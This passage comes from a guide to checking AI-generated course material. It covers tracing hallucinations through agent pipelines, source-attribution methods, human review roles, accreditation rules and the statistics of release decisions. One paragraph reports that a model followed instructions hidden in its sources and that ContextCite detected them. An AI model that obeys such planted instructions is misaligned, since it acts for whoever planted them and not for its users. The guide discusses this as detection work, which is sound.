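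Some errors become harder to recognize as they pass through several agents. In one AI-Q run, a research agent invented a procedure, with commands, for scheduling changes to a computer cluster's size, and cited the real Google documentation. The orchestrator condensed this to a vague remark about "scheduled bounds" and kept the citation. Its sentence was faithful to the research agent's notes, so only a test of the notes themselves revealed the invention.

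The differences between agents may have more to do with the models than with the stages. AI-Q's orchestrator ran on GPT-5.2, and its research agents ran on the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B. MS-Agent also used its strongest model for the orchestrator. In both systems, hallucinations made up a smaller share of the orchestrator's errors than of the research agents' errors. TrajectoryKit used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, at every stage and showed no such shift, with hallucinations causing 95% of the errors in its final reports. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effect of model strength separately. That would require running one system with the same model in every role, then with another model in every role.

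### Two small changes

The researchers then used their findings to make two changes to AI-Q, testing each separately on 50 questions. The first gave the orchestrator extracts from the cited pages instead of the research notes. The second added an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt not to use information without citations.

| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% (±3.9) | 87.6% (±3.0) |
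| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% (±4.1) | 94.1% (±2.0) |
| Extra instruction | 69.6% (±3.2) | 91.0% (±2.3) |

The gain of about 5 points in recall is only slightly larger than the standard errors, shown in brackets. All versions answered the same questions, so the comparison is more precise than the standard errors imply, but the gain could still be partly luck. The quality of the reports, scored by a separate automatic measure, hardly changed.

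With the extra instruction, sentences without any citation fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. Citation errors as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%, so other kinds of citation error must have grown as a share. The model probably added citations that did not cover the whole sentence. A producer who tries a similar instruction should check the new citations rather than only count them.

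Both changes are cheap enough to copy, and the first one is similar to selecting passages before writing.

### Asking a model to read the log

A simpler idea is to give a model the complete log and ask which step went wrong. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 693 logs of agents answering questions and using software tools, 443 of which ended in a wrong result. The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the responsible step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Longer logs were harder. GPT-5 was right in 40.3% of cases with up to five steps but only 23.9% with eleven or more.

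The task is hard for people too, as human annotators initially agreed on the step 77.9% of the time. The test also leaves out easy logs, because the researchers removed those on which four models gave identical answers. Newer models may do better. Even so, asking once for the step that caused the error is a poor substitute for checking one level at a time.

It also assumes that a single step caused the error. When there are several, *AgentHallu* counts the earliest. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) reviews other methods for finding errors in agent logs and notes that they all assume one decisive error, whereas in practice small errors can accumulate. For example, the filter sentence lost its conditions in one step and its citation in another.

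### Checking that a step was the cause

A log shows where unsupported content first appeared, which is good evidence about the cause but not proof. Even if M1 had kept "in dry dust", the model might have dropped it when it simplified the draft.

*AgentHallu* defines a step as responsible if correcting it and rerunning the later steps turns the wrong result into a right one. A producer can use this definition as a test. For the filter sentence, the producer would rewrite M1 as "Type P: up to 8 h in dry dust [A]; failed after 5 h in humid air [B]" and rerun the drafting and simplification.

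One rerun is not enough, because the model may write something different each time. Suppose the producer runs the last two steps ten times with the old M1 and ten times with the corrected one. If the conditions appear in none of the first ten lessons and nine of the second ten, merging was the main cause. If they appear in only four of the second ten, a later step also tends to remove them, and correcting the merge prompt alone will not be enough. This test takes 40 model requests per error, so it makes most sense for errors that recur.

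### Finding support without a log

Many lessons have no log, for instance because the producer bought them or made them in a chat window. The first option is then to look for source passages that support a claim. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets readers check one phrase instead of a whole sentence. The reader highlights the phrase, and a model rewrites it as a self-contained statement and copies out the source text that supports the statement. Software then searches the sources for the copied text and, if the text isn't there, prompts the model again, up to five times.

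The method greatly reduces how much there is to read, but it often selects too little text. The table shows results for texts that had no citations to start from. An automatic checker judged whether the selected text supported the self-contained statement. Length excludes common words such as "the".

| Text that the checker received | Supported, summaries | Length, summaries | Supported, answers | Length, answers |
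|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the sources | 84.5% | 1,682 words | 71.0% | 4,637 words |
| Only the text that LAQuer selected | 49.7% | 32 words | 65.4% | 38 words |

In the researchers' own small check, the selected text supported only 39% of statements from summaries, while all the sources together supported 91.5%. The selected text often left out the document's broader subject. For a claim about a Supreme Court nominee's confirmation hearings, the method found text about the issues discussed but nothing that mentioned the Supreme Court. In the course, it might return "failed after 5 hours" without the heading that identifies the filter being tested.

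Hirsch, Wan and colleagues reuse LAQuer's prompt in their own method to find supporting text. They also check whether the selected passages together support the sentence, and if not, the model searches again. This check is worth adding when using LAQuer on a lesson.

LAQuer looks for supporting passages after the text is written, so a passage it finds may support a claim without being what the model used. The method also helps least when the claim is wrong. For example, no passage supports "Type P filters protect you for 8 hours", so a careful search would return nothing, even though the sentence almost certainly comes from a misreading of A-0214.

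### Removing passages to see what changes

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that can find the misread passage. If a passage led the model to write something, removing that passage should make the model less likely to write it. The method needs the model, the prompt and the sources, but no record of intermediate texts.

Suppose the model received A-0214, B-0037 and a passage from document F, which copies its figure from manual A. Software removes different combinations of passages and measures the probability that the model still writes "8 hours". The table below shows invented results. Its last column gives the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which the method uses because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. B-0037 has no effect on the results.

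| Passages from A and F | Probability of "8 hours" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.92 | 2.4 |
| A only | 0.91 | 2.3 |
| F only | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.2 |

The 8 hours must come from either manual A or F, because the probability falls sharply when both are missing. Removing one passage at a time would be misleading here. Without A, the log-odds fall only from 2.4 to 2.2, and without F they fall even less, so each appears to have hardly any influence.

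ContextCite therefore removes random combinations and fits a score for each passage, so that the scores of the passages present add up to roughly the observed log-odds:

log-odds ≈ constant + sum of the scores of the passages present

When all combinations are equally common, A's score is the average log-odds with A minus the average without it. That is (2.4 + 2.3) / 2 − (2.2 − 2.2) / 2, or about 2.4. F's score is about 2.3 and B's is 0. These scores point to A and F and show that the "[B]" in the sentence does not reflect what the model used.

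Testing every combination of hundreds of passages is impossible. Usually only a few passages matter, so the method favours solutions in which most scores are zero, which lets it work with few removals. In one example with 98 source sentences, 32 removals were enough. In tests on two small models, removing the top-scoring sentences reduced the probability of the original statement more than removing sentences chosen by other methods, such as similarity of meaning.

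ContextCite can also help find planted text. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the sources and the model followed them, the method ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

The method needs the probability that the model assigns to a given sentence, which a service that returns only finished text doesn't provide. It also applies to only one generative step at a time. In the logged example, the model that wrote L1 saw only D1, so removing A-0214 from the source set would not change L1 unless the producer also reran every step in between. A later method, from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), trains a simpler stand-in model to predict the effects of removals.

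### When the claim comes from memory

Removing passages works less well for deciding whether a claim came from a passage or from the model's training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) measured how well several methods tell the two apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and removing all of them scored 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite, tested on one small model, scored 0.51, no better than chance.

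This does not contradict the earlier results, because ranking passages by their influence is a different task. If the model can get "8 hours" from another document or from memory, removing A-0214 makes little difference even when the model read the figure there. Changing the 8 to a 9 in test versions of the manual and its copies, as described for testing citations, avoids this problem because the model must then output one number or the other.

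Matching text is no better evidence, because the document may also have been in the training data. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) presents a method that compares the model's internal state with and without the document. The method can detect signs that the document was in the training data, but it cannot prove which source a particular sentence came from.

In a few cases, it is possible to search the training data itself. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a search tool for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data is public. For the largest of them, that means 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

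1. Find the longest stretches of the model's answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep those that are long and contain unusual words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each.
4. Combine overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how well they fit the question and the answer.

All the training text is sorted in advance, like a dictionary, so the slowest part of the search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

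A match shows that the model could have seen those words in training. The researchers warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer, or even that the document supports it. For example, the phrase "protect you for 8 hours" might match an advertisement for insect repellent.

The tool also misses rewording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code with changed names, a much smaller change than a model makes when it simplifies a manual. For longer snippets, the tool fell 30 to 45 points behind a competing method at ranking the true source, because each changed name broke the match.

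Most course producers will use a model whose training data is secret, so they can't do this search. They can instead ask the model how long type P filters last without giving it any documents. If it answers 8 hours, it could have written the sentence from memory, and the test with the changed number is the best way to find out whether it did.

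## Organizing human review

Automatic checks and logs show where a lesson may be wrong, but a person still has to decide whether it is fit to teach. Few people are good at every part of this review, because comparing a claim with its source passage takes patience, noticing a missing warning takes knowledge of the subject, and spotting a misleading quiz question takes experience with learners.

### Who does what

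A workable arrangement has four roles:

| Role | Sees | Judges | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source checker | One claim at a time, its cited passage with the surrounding paragraph, and the original page | Whether the passage supports the whole claim | The verdict, the deciding passage and the time taken |
| Subject reviewer | The whole lesson, the list of required points, the open conflicts and the source checker's findings | Whether the lesson is true and current, and what it leaves out | Each correction with its reason, and each decision on a conflict |
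| Teaching reviewer | The lesson as learners will get it, including audio, quizzes and answer keys | Whether the examples, analogies and quizzes teach the right thing | Each change to an example or question |
| Named signer | The final version, all changes and anything still open | Whether the others have finished and the lesson may go out | Name, date, and the versions of the lesson and source set |

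In a small team, one person can fill two roles, but whoever prompted the model should not be the source checker. They know what they wanted the lesson to say and may read that into it.

The source checker goes first, so that the subject reviewer doesn't spend time on sentences that misreport a manual. The teaching reviewer goes third, to avoid polishing examples that the subject reviewer may remove. Every sentence that the subject or teaching reviewer changes goes back to the source checker before anyone signs.

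For example, the corrected draft on type P filters gives their life as up to 8 hours in dry dust and mentions a failure after 5 hours in humid air. The source checker compares each sentence with its source passage and approves both claims. The subject reviewer notices that someone in a damp tunnel still wouldn't know when to change the filter, and asks the manufacturer. The teaching reviewer sees that the quiz question "How long does a type P filter last?" has two defensible answers, and adds the conditions to the question. If the teaching reviewer also shortens "up to 8 hours" to "8 hours", the source checker can catch the change on the second pass.

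Teaching experience does not replace subject expertise. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 graduates with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while an AI judge flagged the mistake. One rater commented that they didn't know enough about the subject to judge the point.

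Reviewers' expertise also has to match the subject closely. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists check AI-written research reports. People who worked on one branch of language model research were often slower and less accurate on a neighboring branch. Adding a second reviewer from a slightly different field helped less than expected, because that person often deferred to the first.

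The teaching reviewer finds faults that checking claims against the source would miss. In *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models*, one lesson stopped mid-sentence in the second of five chapters, and some diagrams didn't display. The educator also revised the narration to make clear that the framework it taught was new, because learners might otherwise have thought it was established.

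### Recording corrections

A good record shows what changed and why. This is an invented entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place | Lesson 4, sentence 31, version 3 |
| Old text | "Type P filters last 8 hours [A-0214]." |
| New text | "Type P filters last up to 8 hours in dry dust [A-0214]." |
| Kind of error | Distortion: lost limit and condition |
| Found by | Source checker |
| Automatic verdict | Fully supported |
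| Time | 6 minutes |

The automatic verdict is worth keeping because this entry shows an error the checker missed. Several such entries would be a reason to change the checker's instructions.

Records like this are rare. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) provides something similar for human tutors in British classrooms who supervised messages drafted by Google's LearnLM. The tutors flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts (0.1%), a count that excludes any errors they missed. For each flagged error, the paper lists the original text, the tutor's edit and the kind of error. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) used a course's version history as its record. The corrections fell into four groups: agreement with the textbook, mathematical correctness, whether the material belonged in that week, and the order of teaching.

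The amount of editing is weak evidence of a lesson's quality by itself, because careless reviewers would also make few edits. In *Shiksha Copilot* (2025), teachers reviewed AI-written lesson plans for schools with few resources and made few edits overall, which the paper presents as a sign of reliable content. The teachers did find that the learning outcomes were often superficial and needed extensive changes.

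### An economics course with a named checker

The most detailed account of named review is *Verified, not generated*, in which Canh Thien Dang and An Nguyen describe a compulsory first-year economics course at a British university. The course has two halves, each worth up to 50 marks in the final exam. In 2024/25, the lecturer for the second half uploaded slides, readings and assessment guidance to NotebookLM. For each of five weeks, they generated a ten-minute podcast, a set of frequently asked questions and a study guide with a quiz.

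A graduate teaching assistant, who also led the tutorials, reviewed everything against the source documents before release. The teaching assistant checked that the definitions matched the slides, the models and diagrams used the course's terms, the examples suited the level, and the documents supported the quiz answers. When something was vague or off-target, the assistant revised the prompt or regenerated the section. Students saw the label "AI-generated and academically verified".

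The first half had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before. Dang and Nguyen therefore compared how the average marks in each half changed:

| Half of the course | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, never with AI materials | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
| Second, with checked AI materials in 2024/25 | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |

The difference between the two changes is 0.73 − (−1.61) = 2.34 marks out of 50. The study covers 170 students, but only the 85 in the second year had access to the materials.

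Most of the advantage comes from the fall in the first half. Students may have caused that fall by moving revision time to the half with new materials, although Dang and Nguyen found no clear sign of this. The average advantage also depends on the five students who scored lowest in the second half in 2023/24. Without them, it shrinks to 1.56 marks, which could be due to chance.

The result for weaker students is more robust. The share of second-half marks below 30, the boundary for an upper-second degree, fell from 23.5% to 10.6%, while in the first half, which had no materials, it rose from 7.1% to 18.8%. The second half therefore improved by 24.7 percentage points relative to the first, and the improvement remains when the lowest scorers are removed. Almost half of it comes from the decline in first-half performance.

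The study compared checked materials with no materials, so it doesn't show whether the checking helped. Unchecked podcasts and quizzes might have produced the same gain. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge this and suggest randomly giving students checked or unchecked versions of the same material.

One person estimated that producing and checking one week's set took about 30 minutes. Listening to the podcast once takes ten of those minutes, leaving 20 to generate the materials and check the rest. That is enough time to notice a wrong definition or an odd example, but hardly enough to trace every claim to a passage. The paper gives no count of corrections, so the number of errors the assistant removed is unknown. Dang and Nguyen recommend that other courses log the checking time and the changes for each item.

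Students trusted the graduate teaching assistant (GTA). One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA." Dang and Nguyen warn that a label indicating human review can remain after the review has become superficial.

### A sign-off without full records

A larger operation shows how a review process can be laid out before there is evidence that it works. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn, 2026) describes a pipeline that produced about 3,000 pages of training material on systems of AI agents, for professionals preparing for an Nvidia certification exam. The plan has three layers of review: automated checks, approval by subject experts, and a permanent record of both.

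Nguyen and colleagues report that the automated checks showed 95% accuracy on a sample of 20 examples and no invalid references among 268. Only 5 of 10 chapters met the target for teaching concepts in a suitable order. They also state that the expert sign-off is "fully specified but not yet fully evidenced in execution records", so readers can't tell how much of the material an expert has approved.

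An accuracy of 95% on 20 examples means 19 correct answers, which is weak evidence of overall accuracy. Even if the examples were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 75% to nearly 100%. For a course with 1,200 claims, that means anywhere from 2 to 300 errors. If 180 of the claims were wrong, a random sample of 20 would still have about a one in six chance of including at most one of them.

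The 268 references are a much larger sample, but they appear to be cross-references between chapters, so their validity doesn't show whether the sources support the lessons. Three learners who studied only this material passed the exam, which is an encouraging sign about its coverage but can't reveal errors that the exam didn't test.

### How many errors people miss

People who review AI-written text miss many errors, even in their own field. Huang and colleagues recruited doctoral students to check claims in reports on questions the students had written. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the rest, and most of these contained a planted error, such as a lost qualifier or a misattributed citation. The students judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting all the hidden claims would have scored over 80%, so the students must have accepted many false ones.

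These students had to search the research literature, so their task was closer to the subject reviewer's than to that of a source checker, who has the cited passage at hand. The project took over 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, including repeat rounds. In the pilot, attention also faded over long sessions. A subject reviewer can't research all 1,200 claims at that pace and should look up only those that seem doubtful or affect safety.

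Spotting misleading claims is harder than confirming accurate ones. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), people who checked articles about data with the help of an AI tool recognized misleading claims in 15 of 29 cases. The tool did so in 12, and both got nearly all the accurate claims right. Such reviewers would score well on a lesson whose claims are mostly accurate, even if they missed about half of the misleading ones.

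Dong and colleagues tested whether people notice when an AI reviewer is wrong. They changed 26 of the AI judge's scores for the teaching videos by at least two points on a five-point scale. The raters knew that the judge could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. They disagreed with the altered scores 44% of the time and with good scores 10% of the time. Even when the altered score was four points off, they objected in only 55% of cases.

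Software also has trouble detecting omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports a test of several AI reviewing systems on ten research papers containing 100 planted errors. All the systems struggled with omissions, and seven errors were missed by every system. The subject reviewer therefore needs to compare the lesson with the list of required points even if the software reports nothing missing.

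### Show the passage before the verdict

Reviewers catch more errors when they see the source text than when they see an AI explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 members of the public check AI-written answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages found by a search, and the third had an AI explanation of the answer.

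| Material | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns follow from the published accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted. With 30% wrong answers, the share caught is:

caught = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

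For the group with passages, this gives (0.831 − 0.647 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 81%. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the difference between 81% with the explanation and 86% with the full article could be chance.

The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers told the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check it. However, an automatic checker that wrongly passes a claim would similarly give the reviewer a plausible argument for a false statement. People with the full article did best on answers that combined several points, so a reviewer should always be able to open the source page for a passage.

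Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

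Yet advice from AI can help reviewers. Huang and colleagues' specialists gave their own verdicts first, then saw a checking model's verdicts and evidence and could change their minds. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over three rounds with increasingly capable models. In the first round, the model helped them correct 22.4% of the hidden claims and misled them on 2.8%. Dong and colleagues' raters also moved closer to the reference scores after seeing the AI's scores. Neither study had a group that reviewed its answers again without AI, so part of the gain may come from the second look.

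The order may explain the difference. In both studies where AI helped, people made their own judgment first, whereas the radiologists and Irons and colleagues' participants could see the AI output while they were deciding. The studies differ in many other ways, but asking for the human verdict first takes almost no extra effort. The source checker should read the claim and passage, record a verdict, and only then see the automatic one. If the two verdicts differ, the source checker looks again and passes unresolved cases to the subject reviewer. If warnings appear alongside the text, as they do for teachers in TeachMateGPT, reviewers may take the absence of a warning as approval.

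If a list contains only flagged claims, the source checker knows that the software flagged every one. To avoid this, the producer can mix in unflagged claims, put all the claims in random order and remove the labels. The producer can also add a few deliberate errors to measure how many the source checker catches, provided that the software keeps those errors out of the real lesson.

### Using software for the teaching review

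*Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024) describes the test in which agreement between Oak National Academy's automatic rater and teachers rose from 0.17 to 0.32. Nineteen teachers and GPT-4o rated the same 311 AI-written quiz questions, using a five-point scale for whether the wrong options were close enough to the right one to challenge pupils.

The model was much stricter than the teachers, giving a lower score for 75% of questions and the same score for only 19%. After the researchers added the teachers' reasons and some example questions to its instructions, it scored 62% of questions lower and 27% the same. The added guidance came from the same set of questions, so the gain on new questions may be smaller. Only one teacher scored each question, so it is unknown how closely two teachers would have agreed.

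A rater that is too strict is safer than one that is too lenient, because it sends more questions to a person. But the rating measures how difficult the options are, not whether the answer key is faithful to a source. A question with the options 5, 8 and 12 hours might score well even if it never mentions humidity. The ratings can help decide which questions the teaching reviewer should read first, but someone still has to answer each question from the lesson and compare their answer with the key.

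### What accreditors require

In medicine, much of this division of labor is already a condition of accreditation. The Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) oversees providers of courses for doctors. For slides, handouts and other fixed material made with AI, ACCME's *Guidance on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the provider must:

- have named, qualified people review and approve it before learners see it
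- check it for factual errors and invented content
- screen it for bias
- keep a version history that shows who reviewed what, and when
- have experienced clinicians confirm that it is accurate and scientifically valid

Providers should tell learners which AI tool they used, what they used it for, who verified the output, and how. The guidance advises against using AI to write assessment answers that learners can see, unless experts review them with particular rigor.

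ACCME's *Urgent Alert on the Use of AI in Accredited CE* (April 2026) covers AI that responds to learners during a course. Providers must test it on defined clinical scenarios, retest it when the model or prompts change, and give a qualified professional the power to stop it. The provider remains solely responsible even if a vendor built the system, and ACCME can suspend its accreditation. Neither document specifies how many claims to check or how many errors are acceptable, so a provider might satisfy the wording about fixed material by having someone read it quickly and sign off.

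Accountancy has also been revising its rules. A September 2025 draft required subject experts to review any course developed by technology before the course could be approved, according to Citizen Portal's account of a committee meeting. The National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA) and the accountants' institute AICPA approved revised standards in May 2026 (Scruggs, 2026, *NASBA/AICPA Approve Revisions to the Statement on Standards for CPE*).

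NASBA also approved a program built with Nguyen and colleagues' pipeline, although the pipeline's records don't fully document expert sign-off. NASBA reviews a program's design and delivery, so its approval is weak evidence that individual claims are correct.

These rules wouldn't apply to a course on dust filters, but ACCME's list is a sensible minimum for any course in which an error could injure someone.

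### Reading everything, the flags, or a sample as well

How much to read depends on a few assumptions. Suppose 120 of the 1,200 claims are unsupported, and the automatic checker's strict setting flags 290 claims, including 104 of the unsupported ones. The source checker needs five minutes per claim and recognizes 80% of the errors they read, roughly the rate among Irons and colleagues' participants who had passages. Errors in 200 of the claims could cause injury. These claims are as likely as the rest to be unsupported, and the automatic checker is as likely to miss their errors.

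| Claims that the source checker reads | Number | Hours | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,200 | 100 | 96 | 24 |
| Flagged claims | 290 | 24 | 83 | 37 |
| Flagged claims and 100 random others | 390 | 33 | 85 | 35 |
| Flagged claims, all safety claims and 100 random others | 542 | 45 | 87 | 33 |

Reading everything takes four times as long as reading the flags and finds 13 more errors, each of which takes about six extra hours to find. The random sample finds only one or two errors in eight hours, but its purpose is to test whether the checker is working. If the sample turned up ten errors, the checker would be missing far more than expected, and someone would have to read the rest.

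Expert review of a sample can show how often an automatic checker accepts wrong claims. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts read 100 claims that a checker had accepted and found five errors. All five were small deviations, such as a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. After adjusting for how they had chosen the claims, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 6.7%.

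A second automatic judge would have flagged most of these errors. Of the accepted claims that it disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of those chosen at random. These percentages suggest counts of only 3 in 11 and 2 in 89, so the difference is uncertain. Even so, reviewers' time is better spent on claims that two checkers disagree about than on random ones.

The fourth plan seems best for the invented course, because a person reads every claim that could lead to injury. Its 45 hours don't include the other roles. If each lesson takes the subject reviewer two hours, the teaching reviewer an hour and a half and the signer half an hour, the 12 lessons need another 48 hours. The total is 93 hours, or nearly eight per lesson, not counting time to recheck the changed sentences.

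The five minutes per claim is the least certain assumption. Participants in Irons and colleagues' study took 33 seconds to check a short answer with passages, while Huang and colleagues' project took about 25 minutes per claim. At those speeds, the source checker would need 5 hours or 230 hours to check the 542 claims. A producer should time the review of the first lesson before promising a date for the other 11.

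The source checker would still miss about 4 of the 20 errors expected among the 200 safety claims. A second person checking those claims independently would need another 17 hours and, if they also caught 80% of the errors, would leave about one undetected. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the two people's oversights are unrelated, when two careful people may well miss the same error in a sentence that reads smoothly.

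## Deciding on release and correcting errors afterwards

The review plan chosen for the invented course would leave about 33 unsupported claims among the 1,200, so the person who signs off on the lessons needs a rule for which errors are acceptable and how many. The producer should write this rule before seeing any results, because almost any number of errors can look acceptable when the launch date is close.

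### A release rule based on harm

The rule depends on what could happen to a learner who believes the error. These are invented limits for the course:

| Claims | Worst likely result of an error | Rule for release |
|---|---|---|
| 200 safety claims, such as how long a filter lasts | Injury | No known errors and no open conflicts, after two people have independently checked every claim against the source page |
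| 1,000 other claims, such as the year a manual came out | Confusion or a lost quiz mark | At most 20 errors (2%), tested on a random sample |

A lesson may have "no known errors" only because nobody has checked it, so the rule also states how much checking is required first. Even after that checking, about one error would probably remain among the safety claims.

The producer also needs to test whether errors in the other claims stay within their ceiling. The course can pass if a random sample of 300 of the 1,000 claims contains no more than two errors. If 21 or more of the 1,000 were wrong, a sample would contain so few errors less than 3% of the time. If the sample contains three or more, correcting only those isn't enough, because the unread claims probably contain errors at a similar rate. The producer has to review more claims and then draw a new sample.

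A 2% ceiling is stricter than it may seem. About 29 of the 33 remaining errors would be in the 1,000 other claims, a rate of 2.9%, so the course would probably fail. Reading every claim once would still leave about 20. A producer who can't do a second reading could set a higher ceiling for minor errors, but should do so openly and in advance.

If a doubtful claim covers something learners need, holding back the lesson containing it and releasing the other 11 is better than deleting the claim.

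### No serious errors in 300 claims

Suppose that after all corrections, someone reads 300 claims chosen at random from the 1,200 and finds no serious errors. There could still be some in the rest. If a share *p* of all claims had serious errors, the chance of finding none in 300 would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. A shortcut called the *rule of three* gives the same answer:

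upper limit ≈ 3 / claims checked = 3 / 300 = 1%

An error rate of 1% across 1,200 claims would mean 12 errors. This is an upper limit at the 95% confidence level, so the true number may well be lower.

The rule of three doesn't account for the sample covering a quarter of the course. Any remaining errors must be among the other 900 claims. If the course contained 10 serious errors, the chance that all of them fell outside the sample would be about 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. With 11 errors, it would be 4.2%. The upper limit is therefore 10 errors rather than 12.

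Both limits assume that the claims were sampled at random. Checking three whole lessons would also cover about 300 claims, but it is a bad substitute. If all the serious errors were in one of the 12 lessons, perhaps because it used an old edition of a manual, a check of three lessons would miss that lesson 75% of the time.

The limits also hold only if the reader recognizes every serious error. If they recognize 80%, the upper limit rises from 10 to 13, and if they recognize half, it rises to 22. The result applies only to the version they read, so it doesn't cover the new text if a model later simplifies the lessons.

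Sampling is a poor way to show that a course has no serious errors. To rule out even one serious error with 95% confidence, someone would have to read 95% of the claims, so the release rule requires people to read all 200 safety claims.

### Errors that neither reviewer found

When two people review the same lessons separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. Together they have found 25 different errors.

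The first reviewer found 10 of the second reviewer's 15 errors, or two-thirds. If they also found two-thirds of all the errors in the lessons, their 20 errors imply a total of 30:

total ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

unfound ≈ 30 − 25 = 5

Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal populations from the share of marked animals in a second catch.

This estimate assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the lessons contain 10 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones. Both reviewers find all the obvious errors, the first also finds 10 subtle ones, and the second finds 5 others. The counts would be the same as before, with 20 and 15 errors and 10 in common, but 25 errors would remain instead of 5.

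The reviewers also have to work independently. If the second has seen the first one's notes, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The estimate will be too high if one concentrates on numbers and the other on missing conditions, because they will find fewer of the same errors. False alarms also tend to raise it, so someone should confirm each error before counting it. Neither reviewer will find a condition that the conversion software dropped from the text they both received.

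Chance can also shift the estimate noticeably when the counts are this small. With 8 shared errors instead of 10, the estimate would be about 38 errors in total, with 10 or 11 unfound. Because some errors are nearly always harder to find than others, it is safer to treat the estimate of 5 unfound errors as a minimum.

### Converting flags into an error rate

Suppose an automatic checker flags 10.3% of the claims in a draft. Some of those flags are false alarms, and the checker also misses some errors. The flag rate is therefore:

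flag rate = catch rate × error rate + false alarm rate × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives:

error rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In its book test, VeriTrail's lenient setting caught 70.8% of errors and had a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. With those rates, the estimated error rate is (0.103 − 0.036) / (0.708 − 0.036), or about 10%, which is about 120 of the 1,200 claims. This is close to the 10.3% flag rate only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out.

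The formula assumes that the checker performs as well on the course as it did in the test. The estimate changes a lot if it doesn't:

| Catch rate | False alarm rate | Estimated error rate | Claims with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.8% | 3.6% | 10.0% | 120 |
| 55.9%, as in VeriTrail's news test | 3.6% | 12.8% | 154 |
| 70.8% | 8% | 3.7% | 44 |
| 70.8% | 12% | −2.9% | Impossible |

A negative result means at least one of the rates is wrong for this course. The producer can measure both rates on claims the subject reviewer has already judged, but a few dozen claims will give only rough values.

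The formula also stops working once people have corrected the flagged claims. In the first row, the checker catches about 85 of the 120 errors. After someone fixes those, nearly all remaining flags are false alarms, and the formula gives an error rate of about zero, although about 35 errors remain. The estimate is useful for deciding whether a draft is good enough to review, but for the final decision, a person has to read a new random sample.

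### Correcting a released lesson

Learners need a simple way to report errors, and someone has to read the reports. If a report concerns safety, the producer should post a warning or take the lesson down before investigating. The correction then has six steps:

1. *Reproduce the error.* Open the exact version that the learner used and confirm that it contains the error. It may be only in the audio, for example if the speech software misread a number.
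2. *Trace it.* Use the log to find the source passage or generative step that caused it, then check other claims that came from there.
3. *Find every copy.* Search the lessons, quizzes, answer keys, slides, audio scripts and translations.
4. *Fix them all.* Correct the claim once, update each copy from it, and have the source checker compare each one with the source.
5. *Notify learners.* Give the old text, the new text and what to do differently.
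6. *Record the cause.* Note what went wrong, who found it, how long the correction took and what will change.

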